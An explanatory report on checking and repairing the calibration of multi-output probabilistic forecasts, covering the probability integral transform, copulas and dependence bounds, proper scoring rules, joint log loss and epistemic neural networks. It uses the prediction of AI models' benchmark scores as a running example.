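# Joint calibration of multi-output predictions: what the probability integral transform can check and repair when outputs are correlated

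## Predictive distributions, the probability integral transform and the meanings of calibration

Calibration is the agreement between forecast probabilities and the outcomes that follow. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Joint calibration applies to forecasts of several related quantities at once, and it also requires the forecasts to correctly describe how likely the quantities are to be high or low together. The usual tool for checking forecasts of a single numerical quantity is the probability integral transform, or PIT, which turns each outcome into a number between 0 and 1. Meteorologists and economists have long applied it to one quantity at a time. Much of the difficulty with several outputs arises because these separate checks don't test whether the forecasts correctly describe how the quantities vary together.

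For example, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected the public scores of 84 AI models on 133 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Only 23.3% of the model-benchmark pairs had a score, and they built a program, BenchPress, to predict the rest. Its median error on scores hidden from it was 4.6 points. Each prediction can also have a 90% interval. They set the interval's width by conformal calibration, which uses past errors to make about nine in ten intervals contain the true score.

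Suppose a reader has such intervals for an upcoming model's scores on five benchmarks. If misses on different benchmarks were independent, the probability that all five intervals contain the model's scores would be 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. If a miss on one benchmark always came with misses on the other four, it would be 0.9. The intervals alone give no reason to prefer either figure. Zeng and Papailiopoulos remark that benchmark scores are "clearly not independent measurements": models that do well at fixing real software bugs also tend to do well at competition mathematics. This makes shared misses plausible but doesn't prove that they occur. BenchPress already uses this common pattern in its predictions, so the probability depends on whether its remaining errors are correlated across benchmarks.

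### Marginals, joint forecasts and copulas

A predictive distribution is a forecast that gives a probability distribution over the outcome instead of a single number. Its cumulative distribution function (CDF), F, gives the probability F(y) that the outcome is y or less. The central 90% interval runs from the point where F reaches 0.05 to the point where it reaches 0.95.

With two outputs, the joint forecast is the predictive distribution of the pair. Its CDF, H(y₁, y₂), is the probability that the first outcome is at most y₁ and the second at most y₂. The marginal of an output is its own predictive distribution, F₁ or F₂, with the other output ignored. The five benchmark intervals describe five marginals. What they lack is the dependence, and a theorem that Abe Sklar published in 1959 isolates it:

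H(y₁, y₂) = C(F₁(y₁), F₂(y₂))

The same formula holds for any number of outputs. The function C, called the copula, is a joint CDF whose marginals are uniform between 0 and 1. When F₁ and F₂ are continuous, only one C satisfies the formula. If the outputs are independent, C(u, v) = uv, so the chance that both scores fall below their forecast medians is C(0.5, 0.5) = 0.25. If the outputs always rise and fall together, C(u, v) is the smaller of u and v, and the same chance is 0.5, even though the marginals F₁ and F₂ have not changed.

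### The transform

The PIT of a forecast is the value of its CDF at the outcome, Z = F(Y). Suppose a forecaster predicts a benchmark score with a normal distribution of mean 70 and standard deviation 5, and the model then scores 76. This score is 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the standard normal CDF at 1.2 is 0.885, so the PIT is 0.885. The forecaster had assigned a probability of 88.5% to a score of 76 or lower. A score of 62 would have given a PIT of 0.055. The central 90% interval runs from 61.8 to 78.2 and contains the score exactly when the PIT lies between 0.05 and 0.95, so a score of 62 is just inside it.

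One PIT value is worth very little. Over many forecasts, though, the values have to spread evenly if the forecasts are right. Let F be continuous and strictly increasing, and let Y really follow F. Then for any u between 0 and 1,

P(Z ≤ u) = P(F(Y) ≤ u) = P(Y ≤ F⁻¹(u)) = F(F⁻¹(u)) = u

and this is the CDF of the uniform distribution. The forecast may change from case to case and may have any shape. Each case still contributes a uniform draw, which is why an analyst can pool forecasts for an easy benchmark and a hard one in a single check. The argument does need F to have an inverse. A joint CDF has none, and H(Y₁, Y₂) is generally not uniform even when the joint forecast is exactly right.

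Writers usually credit the transform to Rosenblatt (1952), though *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) traces it back at least to Pearson (1933). Dawid (1984) proposed it as a test of forecasts. *Evaluating Density Forecasts with Applications to Financial Risk Management* (Diebold, Gunther and Tay, 1998) made it popular, with the histogram of PIT values as the main display.

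### Reading the histogram

Diebold and colleagues also derived the density of the PIT when the forecast is wrong. If outcomes have density g and the forecaster states density f, the PIT has density g(y)/f(y) at u = F(y). Each histogram bar therefore estimates how much more or less often outcomes fall in that part of the forecast distribution than the forecaster predicted.

An overconfident forecaster puts too little probability in the tails, so the ratio is high at both ends and the histogram is U-shaped. An underconfident forecaster produces a hump. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, simulated 10,000 outcomes with a true standard deviation of 1 around a known mean. Three forecasters used that mean with standard deviations of 3/4, 1 and 5/4, and their histograms were U-shaped, flat and humped respectively. Bias tilts the histogram. If the forecast is too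 high, outcomes fall low in the forecast distribution and the bars slope down from left to right; if it is too low, they slope up. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen (2017), in *Verification*, show the downward slope for a forecast whose mean is half a standard deviation too high.

For normal distributions the exact proportions are easy to compute:

| Forecast, when outcomes have standard deviation 1 | PIT below 0.1 | PIT above 0.9 | Outcomes inside the 90% interval |
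|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| Standard deviation 3/4 | 17% | 17% | 78% |
| Standard deviation 5/4 | 5% | 5% | 96% |
| Mean too high by 0.5 | 22% | 4% | 86% |
| Mean too high by 1 or too low by 1, at random | 20% | 20% | 74% |

The last row shows that bias can also produce the U-shaped histogram associated with overconfidence. The "mean-biased" forecaster in Gneiting and colleagues always states the correct spread but the wrong centre, and its errors in opposite directions fill both ends of the histogram. Widening the intervals to correct the apparent overconfidence would repair the coverage but leave the bias unchanged.

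With a small sample, a PIT histogram can be uneven even if the forecasts are calibrated. Gneiting and colleagues find 10 or 20 bars generally adequate. With 100 independent forecasts and 10 bars, each bar of a perfect forecaster's histogram has an expected count of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, so a count of 5 next to a count of 15 is only weak evidence of miscalibration.

### Outcomes that come in steps

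The derivation assumed a continuous F, but many outcomes are discrete. Scores on a 30-question benchmark move in steps of 3.3 points, and a model either passes a safety threshold or fails it. Suppose a correct forecast gives 30% to failure, coded 0, and 70% to a pass, coded 1. Then F(0) = 0.3 and F(1) = 1, so F(Y) can only be 0.3 or 1. It isn't uniform even though the forecast is correct, and collecting more forecasts like this one would not make it so.

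The standard remedy is to spread each outcome at random over the jump that it makes in the CDF. Write F(Y−) for the value of F just below the outcome and let V be a random number, uniform between 0 and 1 and independent of everything else. The randomised PIT is

Z = F(Y−) + V · (F(Y) − F(Y−))

In the example, a failure gives a random value between 0 and 0.3, and a pass gives one between 0.3 and 1. Failures happen 30% of the time and their values cover 30% of the range, so the result is uniform. For a continuous F, the jump has zero height and the formula reduces to F(Y). The random draw adds some noise, so two analysts with the same data will draw slightly different histograms. Statisticians have proposed variants that avoid the random draw.

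Gneiting and Ranjan proved that, for yes-or-no outcomes, the randomised PIT is uniform if and only if the forecasts are calibrated in the everyday sense, meaning that the event happens with frequency p among cases given probability p. With three or more possible outcomes, this equivalence no longer holds.

### Ideal, auto-calibrated and PIT-uniform forecasts

"Calibrated" can refer to several standards of different strength, and the strictest one relevant here is the ideal forecast. Gneiting and Ranjan call a forecast ideal relative to a body of information if it equals the true conditional distribution of the outcome given that information. Two forecasters with different information can therefore issue different forecasts that are both ideal. In *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, Strähl and Ziegel (2015) give an example in which outcomes are normally distributed with mean zero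 and a variance that changes from case to case. One forecaster knows each variance and states the matching normal distribution. The other knows only the distribution of the variances and states a t-distribution, which has heavier tails.

Auto-calibration is defined without reference to outside information. A forecast is auto-calibrated if, among all the cases that received a given forecast distribution, the outcomes follow that distribution. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) explains that a user with no other relevant information should take such a forecast "as is". Gneiting and Resin (2021), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, show that every forecast that is ideal relative to some information is auto-calibrated. An auto-calibrated forecaster may still ignore useful information. For example, someone who has tomorrow's weather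 map but issues the seasonal distribution is auto-calibrated, but not ideal relative to the map.

Auto-calibration in turn implies uniform PIT values, but again the converse is false. Gneiting and Ranjan give a counterexample with outcomes 0, 1 and 2. In half the cases, the forecaster gives these outcomes probabilities 1/2, 1/2 and 0, while the true probabilities are 3/4, 1/4 and 0. In the other half, the forecaster gives 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, while the true probabilities are 1/4, 3/8 and 3/8. Outcome 0 always puts the PIT in the lower half of its range. This outcome occurs 75% of the time in the first group and 25% in the second, which averages to the forecast 50%. The errors in the upper half cancel in the same way, so the pooled histogram is flat even though both forecasts are wrong.

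Auto-calibration is hard to test directly because the check requires many cases with the same forecast distribution, and a system that predicts continuous quantities may never issue the same distribution twice. In *Hierarchies of Calibration*, Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026) describe auto-calibration as "very difficult, if not impossible, to check" for real-valued outcomes. In practice, people test weaker properties, especially whether the PIT is uniform.

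### The unfocused forecaster

The "unfocused" forecaster described by Gneiting and colleagues shows how much that weaker test can miss. Each round has its own mean μ, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the outcome is normal with mean μ and variance 1. The forecaster knows μ but tosses a coin to set τ to +1 or −1, then states an equal mixture of two normal distributions with variance 1, one centred on μ and the other on μ + τ. Every forecast is therefore wrong, because its centre is off by half a standard deviation and its variance is 1.25 instead of 1.

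The PIT values are nonetheless exactly uniform. With outcomes measured from μ, let Φ be the standard normal CDF. The forecast CDF is Φ₊(x) = ½[Φ(x) + Φ(x − 1)] after heads and Φ₋(x) = ½[Φ(x) + Φ(x + 1)] after tails. For any level p, let x be the point where Φ₊(x) = p. Then Φ₋(x − 1) = ½[Φ(x − 1) + Φ(x)] = p as well. So the PIT is at most p exactly when the outcome is at most x after heads, or at most x − 1 after tails. Outcomes follow Φ, so this has probability Φ(x) after heads and Φ(x − 1) after tails. Because the coin is fair, the overall probability that the PIT is at most p is ½[Φ(x) + Φ(x − 1)] = p.

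For p = 0.1, about 17.4% of outcomes land in the lowest tenth of the forecast after heads and about 2.6% after tails, which average to 10%. An analyst who sorted the cases by the coin would therefore see two steeply sloping histograms, while pooling the cases would give a flat one.

The construction is artificial, and Gneiting and colleagues call their forecasters caricatures, but they add that conditional biases like these are frequent in practice. With benchmarks, they could arise if a predictor gave scores that were too high on coding tests and too low on mathematics, and someone had widened its intervals until overall coverage was correct. The shifted centres alone would produce the U shape in the last row of the earlier table, but the extra width can flatten it.

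In this literature, "marginal calibration" means that the average of all the forecast distributions equals the long-run distribution of the outcomes. The unfocused forecaster fails this check because its average forecast is too spread out. From here on, this report uses "calibrated marginals" for a different property, that each of several outputs has uniform PIT values. Resin and colleagues note that some machine-learning authors use "marginal calibration" for a third property, the calibration of each class probability in a classifier.

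### Calibrated but uninformative forecasts, and scoring rules

In the same simulated world, a forecaster can ignore μ and give the long-run distribution of outcomes as the forecast in every round. That distribution is normal with mean 0 and variance 2. Gneiting and colleagues call this the climatological forecaster, after the weather forecaster who always quotes the historical average. The forecast is ideal relative to no information, it is auto-calibrated, and its PIT values are uniform, but it doesn't distinguish one round from another. The equivalent for benchmarks would be to predict every new model's score with the distribution of all past models' scores.

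Diebold and colleagues tried a version of this on simulated financial returns with calm and turbulent periods. They estimated the overall distribution from 4,000 returns and used it, unchanged, as the forecast for each of the next 4,000. The PIT histogram was almost uniform. The problem was visible only in the order of the PIT values, because extreme values came in clusters.

Calibration therefore needs a companion. Gneiting and colleagues propose to maximise sharpness, the concentration of the forecast distributions, subject to calibration. A proper scoring rule rewards both in one number. It is a penalty S(F, y) for stating F when y happens, with the property that if outcomes follow G, the expected penalty is lowest when the forecaster states G:

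E[S(G, Y)] ≤ E[S(F, Y)] for every F, when Y follows G

A scoring rule is strictly proper if the true distribution scores better on average than any other forecast. Under such a rule, a forecaster can't expect to gain by reporting something other than what they believe.

The best-known example is the log score, S(F, y) = −log f(y), the negative logarithm of the forecast density at the outcome. For the earlier forecast with mean 70 and an observed score of 76, the penalty is 3.25 if the standard deviation is 5, 6.11 if it is 2, and 3.40 if it is 10. False precision is penalized heavily here, and vagueness only mildly. A single outcome to which the forecaster gave almost no density can dominate an average of log scores.

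Gneiting and colleagues scored their forecasters over 10,000 rounds. The ideal forecaster here is the one who knows μ and uses it.

| Forecaster | Outcomes inside the 90% interval | Average width of that interval | Average log score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | 1.41 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 | 1.53 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 | 1.75 |

The forecasters have nearly the same coverage, but the log score ranks them correctly. It doesn't show what is wrong with the lower-ranked ones, and without an ideal forecaster in the comparison, we wouldn't know that a score of 1.53 could be improved on.

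Unlike the PIT, the log score carries over to several outputs without modification, provided the forecaster states a joint density. (Other proper rules, such as the energy score, do without one.) In terms of densities, Sklar's formula makes the joint density the product f₁(y₁) · f₂(y₂) · c(u₁, u₂), where c is the density of the copula and u₁ and u₂ are the two PIT values. The joint log score is then

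−log f₁(y₁) − log f₂(y₂) − log c(u₁, u₂)

The first two terms are the log scores of the marginals. The dependence enters only through the third, which is zero for a forecaster who treats the outputs as independent. A reader who multiplies the coverage probabilities of five 90% intervals to get 0.59 makes the same assumption.

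## Why calibrated marginals do not determine the joint forecast

Evidence about the five marginals can neither support nor refute this assumption of independence. This follows from the converse of Sklar's theorem, stated in *An analysis of the Rüschendorf transform* (2013). If C is any copula and F₁ and F₂ are any two distribution functions, then C(F₁(y₁), F₂(y₂)) is a joint CDF with marginals F₁ and F₂. As y₂ grows without limit, F₂(y₂) goes to 1, and the formula reduces to F₁(y₁) because every copula satisfies C(u, 1) = u.

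Suppose two forecasters state the same marginals but different copulas. The PIT values, F₁(Y₁) and F₂(Y₂), don't depend on the copula C, so both forecasters get the same PIT values on any data set. Their coverage rates and marginal log scores are also identical, so collecting more data won't separate them by these measures. Each outcome's PIT values can be exactly uniform whether the two outcomes are independent, rise and fall together or move in opposite directions.

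This applies only to checks that take each output separately. Drawing one histogram per output, for example, discards the information about which PIT values came from the same case. If the analyst keeps the values paired by case, the pairs contain information about the copula. Ziegel and Gneiting (2013), in *Copula Calibration*, point out that once the marginals are calibrated, the remaining task is to predict the vector of PIT values with a copula.

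In their simulation, two outcomes have normal marginals and a dependence whose strength varies from case to case. They measure the dependence by Kendall's tau, which is the chance that two random draws rank the same way on both outputs minus the chance that they rank in opposite ways. The true tau averages 0.5. One forecaster states both marginals correctly but gives only 60% of the true tau. Its PIT values are therefore uniform for each output, but a histogram built from the joint forecast over 4,000 cases shows the error.

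Laajil, Zhalieva and colleagues show a similar failure in *Calibrated Multivariate Distributional Regression with Pre-Rank Regularization* (2026) and note that people still mostly assess the calibration of multi-output models one output at a time.

A model trained only on marginals can still get the dependence right. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes FGN, a Google DeepMind weather model trained with a scoring rule applied to each location and variable separately. The paper compares FGN with GenCast, an earlier model trained on the joint distribution, on forecasts of regional averages and maxima, which depend on how neighbouring locations vary together. On average, FGN scored 8.7% better for regional averages and 7.5% better for regional maxima.

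Alet and colleagues suspect that this result comes from the model's architecture. The training objective can't explain it, they note, because a separate model for each location could do equally well on that objective and miss every spatial correlation. In their architecture, all the randomness in a forecast step of 87 million numbers comes from 32 random inputs that act on the whole globe at once, so the model can hardly vary one place without varying others. Even so, they could learn that the dependence was good only by testing quantities that combine locations.

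### What the marginals guarantee

Calibrated marginals do rule out some joint forecasts. Every copula of two outputs lies between the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds:

max(u + v − 1, 0) ≤ C(u, v) ≤ min(u, v)

For two events with probabilities p and q, the chance of both lies between max(p + q − 1, 0) and min(p, q). Outputs that always rise and fall together attain the upper bound, and outputs that always move in opposite directions attain the lower one. The chance of at least one event is p + q minus the chance of both, so it lies between max(p, q) and min(p + q, 1).

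The chance that n events all happen is at most the smallest of their probabilities, and at least the sum of the probabilities minus n − 1, or zero if that is negative. For the five benchmark intervals, the chance that all five contain the scores is therefore between 0.5 and 0.9. Colonius (2015), in *An invitation to coupling and copulas*, explains that with three or more outputs, no single copula attains the lower bound at every set of thresholds, since three outputs can't all move opposite to one another. At any one set of thresholds, though, some copula does attain it, so the marginals alone can't give tighter bounds.

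Knowing more about each case can narrow the bounds. *Nonparametric Identification and Inference for Counterfactual Distributions with Confounding* (2026) applies them separately at each value of the background variables and then averages the results. Suppose half of all cases have an 18% chance of one event and a 2% chance of another, and the other half have the reverse. Each event has a 10% chance overall, and those two figures alone would allow up to a 10% chance of both. But within each half, the chance of both is at most 2%, so it is at most 2% overall.

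That paper considers a person's outcomes with and without a treatment. Nobody observes both, so even unlimited data would not reveal their copula. Forecasters of several outputs usually don't have this problem, because they eventually see the outcomes together.

### Two risks with a 10% chance each

Suppose a forecaster correctly gives each of two risks a 10% chance of crossing a danger threshold. If the risks are independent, the chance that both cross it is 1%.

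A common alternative is the normal copula, which converts each PIT value to a standard normal score and treats the scores as jointly normal with correlation ρ:

C(u, v) = Φ_ρ(Φ⁻¹(u), Φ⁻¹(v))

Here Φ_ρ is the joint CDF of two standard normal variables with correlation ρ. *Implementing Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk* (2009) calls the Gaussian copula the most commonly used copula, because it is easy to fit and simulate. A standard normal score has a 10% chance of exceeding 1.28. By symmetry, the chance that both scores exceed 1.28 equals the chance that both fall below −1.28, which is Φ_ρ(−1.28, −1.28) = 0.032 when ρ = 0.5.

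Knowing the correlation as well doesn't determine the joint forecast either. Suppose the two scores are one shared normal draw half the time and two independent draws otherwise. Each score is still standard normal and their correlation is still 0.5, but the chance of both crossings is now half of 10% plus half of 1%, or 5.5%.

| Dependence between the two risks | Both cross | At least one crosses | Second crosses, given that the first did |
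|---|---|---|---|
| Never cross together | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Independent | 1% | 19% | 10% |
| Normal copula, correlation 0.5 | 3.2% | 16.8% | 32% |
| Shared draw in half of cases, correlation 0.5 | 5.5% | 14.5% | 55% |
| Always cross together | 10% | 10% | 100% |

The marginals determine the chance of at least one crossing to within a factor of two. They constrain the chance of both crossings much less tightly. Assuming independence gives a tenth of the largest value the marginals allow.

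The two rows with correlation 0.5 differ more for rarer events. If each risk has a 1% chance of crossing its threshold, the chance that both cross is 0.13% under the normal copula and 0.5% under the shared draw. If the first risk crosses, the chance that the second does too is 13% under the normal copula and about 50% under the shared draw. Under a normal copula with a correlation below 1, this conditional chance approaches zero as the threshold becomes more extreme, which statisticians call the absence of tail dependence.

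Someone who picks a normal copula for convenience thus makes a strong claim about joint disasters. *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy* (2026) had only marginal densities and joined two of them with a normal copula. It calls this "a useful workaround, but at best a second-best solution", and adds that research has progressed much further on marginal tail risks than on joint ones.

### The average of ten outputs

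Now take ten jointly normal outputs, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and suppose that every pair has correlation 0.5. The variance of their average is

(1/10) · (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 0.55

so its standard deviation is 0.74. A forecaster who assumes independence drops the second term in the bracket and gets a variance of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.32. The resulting 90% interval for the average is ±0.52, and it contains the true average only about 52% of the time, even though all ten marginals are exactly right.

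Each output in this example is the sum of a shared component and a separate one, each with half the variance. Averaging cancels most of the separate components but not the shared one, so coverage falls as the number of outputs grows. With 100 outputs, the forecaster's interval shrinks to ±0.16 and covers the true average only about 18% of the time. Even weak dependence lowers coverage, to 77% for ten outputs with pairwise correlation 0.1.

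For a difference, the error runs the other way. With two of these outputs,

Var(Y₁ + Y₂) = 2 + 2ρ and Var(Y₁ − Y₂) = 2 − 2ρ

If two outputs each have a standard deviation of 1, assuming independence gives a standard deviation of 1.41 for both their sum and their difference. With ρ = 0.5, the true values are 1.73 for the sum and 1.00 for the difference. A nominal 90% interval that assumes independence therefore covers the sum 82% of the time and the difference 98% of the time. A forecaster using such intervals would be overconfident about a model's average score across benchmarks and underconfident about the gap between two of its scores.

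If the dependence is unknown, the standard deviation of the ten-output average could be anything from 0 to 1. It is 0 if every pair has correlation −1/9, because the ten outputs then cancel exactly. *Extreme Negative Dependence and Risk Aggregation* (2014) describes the same problem in finance, where regulators and managers know the distribution of each loss but not the joint distribution, and look for the extreme values a risk measure of the total could take.

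Perfect positive dependence gives a sum its largest variance, but it isn't always the cautious assumption, because it doesn't maximise the probability of every bad outcome. In the two-risk example, the chance of at least one crossing ranges from 10%, if the risks always cross together, to 20%, if they never do.

### When calibrated marginals are enough

For many decisions the copula doesn't matter. Suppose a decision-maker takes one action for each output, and the loss from action aᵢ depends only on outcome Yᵢ. Expectations add up whatever the dependence:

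E[ℓ₁(a₁, Y₁) + … + ℓₙ(aₙ, Yₙ)] = E[ℓ₁(a₁, Y₁)] + … + E[ℓₙ(aₙ, Yₙ)]

Each term on the right depends on only one marginal, so forecasters who agree on the marginals will recommend the same actions and predict the same expected total loss. In every row of the two-risk table, for instance, the expected number of crossings is 0.2. An organisation that can insure against each risk separately and cares only about its average costs needs nothing beyond the marginals.

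The argument assumes that the decision-maker cares about the expected total loss. If two simultaneous losses would bankrupt the organisation, the cost of the second depends on whether the first occurred, so the losses can't simply be added. The argument also assumes that the decision-maker chooses all the actions before seeing any outcomes. Otherwise the first outcome may be a reason to change the second action.

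Uniform PIT values are not enough here, however. The unfocused forecaster's PIT values are uniform, but when its coin lands tails, only 2.6% of outcomes fall in the lowest tenth of its forecast. If protection against such an outcome costs 5% of the loss it prevents, a user who believes the forecast probability of 10% will always buy it and, after tails, will on average spend more than it saves.

The marginals need to be auto-calibrated. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (2021) summarizes the benefits of calibration for a decision-maker as "no regret decision making and accurate loss estimation". Users who act on the forecast at face value can't do better with another rule based on the same forecast, and their average loss matches what they expected. Both guarantees are about averages over many cases, so a hospital could rely on them but couldn't promise any one patient a low expected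 loss.

In classification with several yes-or-no labels, whether marginal probabilities are enough to choose the best prediction depends on how errors are counted. *On Aggregation in Ensembles of Multilabel Classifiers* (2020) compares two ways to count them. If the loss is the share of labels that are wrong, the best prediction is yes for each label with a probability above one half, whether or not the labels are independent. If any mistake makes the whole answer wrong, the best prediction is the most probable combination of labels, which depends on the joint distribution.

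The prediction with the fewest expected errors can be a joint outcome that never occurs. Suppose a system always passes exactly two of three safety tests, and each of the three possible pairs is equally likely. The system then has a 2/3 chance of passing each test. Predicting three passes gives exactly one error each time, and no other prediction has a lower expected number of errors. But the system never passes all three tests, even though multiplying the marginal probabilities would give that outcome a chance of about 30%.

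### Questions that need the joint forecast

The copula matters whenever a question combines several outputs in a way that doesn't split into separate expectations. The ten correlated outputs illustrate the main kinds:

| Quantity | If independent | With pairwise correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the average | 0.32 | 0.74 |
| Standard deviation of the difference between two outputs | 1.41 | 1.00 |
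| Expected value of the largest output | 1.54 | 1.09 |
| Chance that all ten fall below their medians | 0.1% | 9.1% |
| Chance that at least one lands in its top tenth | 65% | 40% |
| Expected value of one output, after another came out at 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Positive dependence makes it far more likely that all ten outputs are low, and less likely that at least one is high. A forecast that ignores this dependence therefore understates some risks and overstates others.

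The last row concerns updating. A forecaster who assumes the outputs are independent can't use the first result to revise the forecasts for the rest. Wen, Osband and colleagues (2021), in *From Predictions to Decisions*, prove a related result for systems that forecast a stream of outcomes one at a time and keep only a running summary of past data. Such a system can forecast nearly as well as the full data would allow only if its summary retains almost all the information in those data about the future outcomes jointly. This is true even if the score counts only the marginal forecasts.

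They also give an example of an "any of" decision. A service recommends two of four films, aiming for the user to enjoy at least one. Half of all users are almost certain to enjoy film 1 and almost certain to dislike film 2, and the reverse is true of the other half. Films 3 and 4 are less divisive. One half of the users have a 73% chance of enjoying film 3 and a 50% chance of enjoying film 4, and for the other half these figures are swapped.

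For a user of unknown type, the marginal probabilities of enjoying films 1 to 4 are 50%, 50%, 62% and 62%. The user will almost always enjoy at least one of films 1 and 2, because each user type likes one of them. Ranking the films by their marginal probabilities instead selects films 3 and 4, which leave a 13% chance that the user enjoys neither. Treating the films as independent selects the same pair, since it puts the chance of enjoying at least one film at 75% for films 1 and 2 and about 85% for films 3 and 4.

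## Dependence between outputs and dependence between questions

In the film example, a service that knew a user's type could treat that user's opinions of the four films as independent. The opinions are linked only because the service doesn't know the type. Wen and colleagues point out that answers are linked in the same way whenever a forecaster is unsure how they arise. One unknown affects many answers, so each answer is evidence about the rest.

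"Joint" can therefore refer to two different things. Suppose a forecaster predicts how several upcoming AI models will score on several benchmarks. One model's scores on five benchmarks are five outputs for one input, and they may all come out low because the model is weaker than expected. Five models' scores on one benchmark are answers to five different questions, and they may all come out low because the forecaster underestimated how hard the benchmark is. (Some authors use the word in a third sense: *Position* (2026) concerns the joint distribution of an input and its label.)

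Either kind of dependence can exist without the other. Suppose each score differs from its forecast by an error with variance 1, and half of that variance is noise specific to that score. If the other half comes from an error about the benchmark's difficulty, independent across benchmarks, then two models' errors on the same benchmark have correlation 0.5, while one model's errors on two benchmarks have correlation 0. If the other half instead comes from an error about the model's ability, independent across models, then the first correlation is 0 and the second is 0.5.

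The formulas for averages apply to both kinds of dependence. If ten models take one misjudged benchmark, their average score has a standard deviation of 0.74, the same as the average of ten correlated outputs. But comparing the outputs within each case can't detect an error shared by all the cases. Such an error can also distort a PIT histogram, because the usual allowance for chance assumes independent forecasts. If 100 forecasts share one mistaken belief, the histogram may slope steeply even though the forecaster had given that mistake a reasonable probability.

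Machine-learning researchers call uncertainty epistemic if more data could reduce it and aleatoric if it comes from randomness that would remain. Alet and colleagues include both in their weather model, FGN. They represent epistemic uncertainty with several separately trained models, and each simulated forecast uses one of these models from its first time step to its last. An error in what that model learned therefore affects the whole forecast.

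### Two agents and a coin

Wen and colleagues illustrate dependence between questions with a coin. Agent 1 is sure that each toss has a 2/3 chance of heads, independently of the other tosses. Agent 2 thinks that the coin always lands the same way, with a 2/3 chance that it is always heads and a 1/3 chance that it is always tails. Before any toss, both agents give every toss a 2/3 probability of heads, so their marginals are identical. Each toss has only one output, so dependence between outputs cannot arise.

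Their forecasts for a run of n tails are very different:

Agent 1: (1/3)ⁿ  Agent 2: 1/3

Agent 1 gives ten tails a probability of 1 in 59,049. The agents also learn differently. After one tail, agent 1 still gives the next tail a probability of 1/3, while agent 2 is certain of it.

Joint log loss measures this difference. It is the log score from the first section, applied to a whole batch of questions x₁, …, xₙ with answers y₁, …, yₙ:

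−ln P̂(y₁, …, yₙ) = −ln P̂(y₁) − ln P̂(y₂ | y₁) − … − ln P̂(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The right-hand side is the total loss of a forecaster who learns each answer before predicting the next. To achieve a low joint loss, the forecaster must therefore update well and start with good probabilities.

Suppose agent 2 is right, and two thirds of a large supply of coins always land heads while the rest always land tails. On a single toss, both agents have an expected loss of 0.64. On ten tosses of one coin, agent 2's expected loss is still 0.64, because the first toss determines the other nine, while agent 1's is 6.4. If each toss instead has an independent 2/3 chance of heads, agent 1's expected loss is again 6.4, and agent 2's loss is infinite whenever the ten tosses include both a head and a tail.

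A long run from one coin is enough to choose between these two agents. Testing whether agent 2 is right to give "always heads" a probability of 2/3 takes many coins, since each coin is only one observation of the unknown.

### What joint log loss says about decisions

*Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) proves two theorems that connect these losses to decisions. The first, stated informally, is that a forecaster can have a small marginal log loss and still choose actions that do no better than random guessing.

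The proof is an example. Take an even number n of labels, each +1 or −1, that are always all equal, with either sign equally likely. An action is a list of n signs, and its reward is

r = 1 − ((a₁y₁ + … + aₙyₙ)/n)²

A list with as many pluses as minuses always earns the maximum reward of 1. A forecaster who correctly gives each label a 50% chance, but treats the labels as independent, expects a reward of 1 − 1/n from every list. With no reason to prefer any list, the forecaster picks one at random and earns 1 − 1/n on average.

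Random guessing does quite well in this example, scoring 0.5 with two labels and 0.9 with ten. The "small" marginal loss is 0.69 per label, the smallest possible because nobody can predict the common sign. The theorem only shows that such decision problems exist. Marginals are enough when losses add up over the questions, as the last section explained.

The second theorem applies to every decision problem with rewards between 0 and 1 that depend only on the labels in the batch. Let D be the forecaster's expected joint log loss minus that of an ideal forecaster who makes perfect use of the same training data. If the forecaster takes the action with the highest expected reward under its joint forecast, its average reward is at most √(2D) below the best achievable.

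The proof uses Pinsker's inequality, by which the absolute differences between two distributions' probabilities, summed over all combinations of labels, total at most √(2D). Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, the forecaster misjudges any action's expected reward by at most half this sum. It may overrate the action it picks and underrate the best one, so the expected reward of its choice can fall short of the best by up to the full sum. Jensen's inequality extends the result to averages over many batches.

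The guarantee is strong only when D is very small. A D of 0.005 limits the shortfall to 0.1, but with a D of 0.5 the limit is 1, which rules out nothing.

### Epistemic neural networks

An ordinary classifier gives probabilities for each question separately, so the only joint forecast we can get from it is their product, which treats the questions as independent. Osband and colleagues use the example of a network that gives a drawing a 50% chance of being a rabbit and a 50% chance of being a duck. The drawing may be ambiguous, and people disagree about it, or the network may have seen too few drawings. In the second case, one person's label would be enough to predict the next person's, but the network's output is the same in both cases.

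An epistemic neural network takes a random index z as an additional input. Each value of z gives one plausible set of answers, and the joint forecast averages over these values:

P̂(y₁, …, yₙ) = average over z of [P̂(y₁ | x₁, z) × … × P̂(yₙ | xₙ, z)]

For agent 2, z would be whether the coin is "always heads" or "always tails". Averaging the probabilities over z before multiplying them would leave the marginals unchanged but remove the dependence. *LAMB* (2026) applies the same formula to a language-model agent that keeps several hypotheses about facts it can't observe. A marginal probability of 0.5 may come from hypotheses that each give 0.5, or from a mix of hypotheses that give 0 and hypotheses that give 1. Only averaging the products distinguishes these cases.

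In an ensemble of networks trained from different random starting points, z selects one of the networks. Osband and colleagues propose a design that needs less compute, the epinet, a small network that takes z and the internal features of an existing network as input and adds a correction to that network's output. Part of the epinet, the prior network, keeps its random starting values throughout training, which makes the outputs vary with z where the training data provide little information. The training loss is an ordinary marginal loss, so, as with FGN, the dependence comes from the architecture.

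On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, adding an epinet hardly changed a standard network's marginal loss. The combined network had a lower joint loss than an ensemble of 100 networks, although it had fewer parameters than two of them. The test batches consisted of ten copies of two photographs, so a system could do well largely by recognising repeats. Osband and colleagues acknowledge this, and got similar results after cropping and flipping each copy differently.

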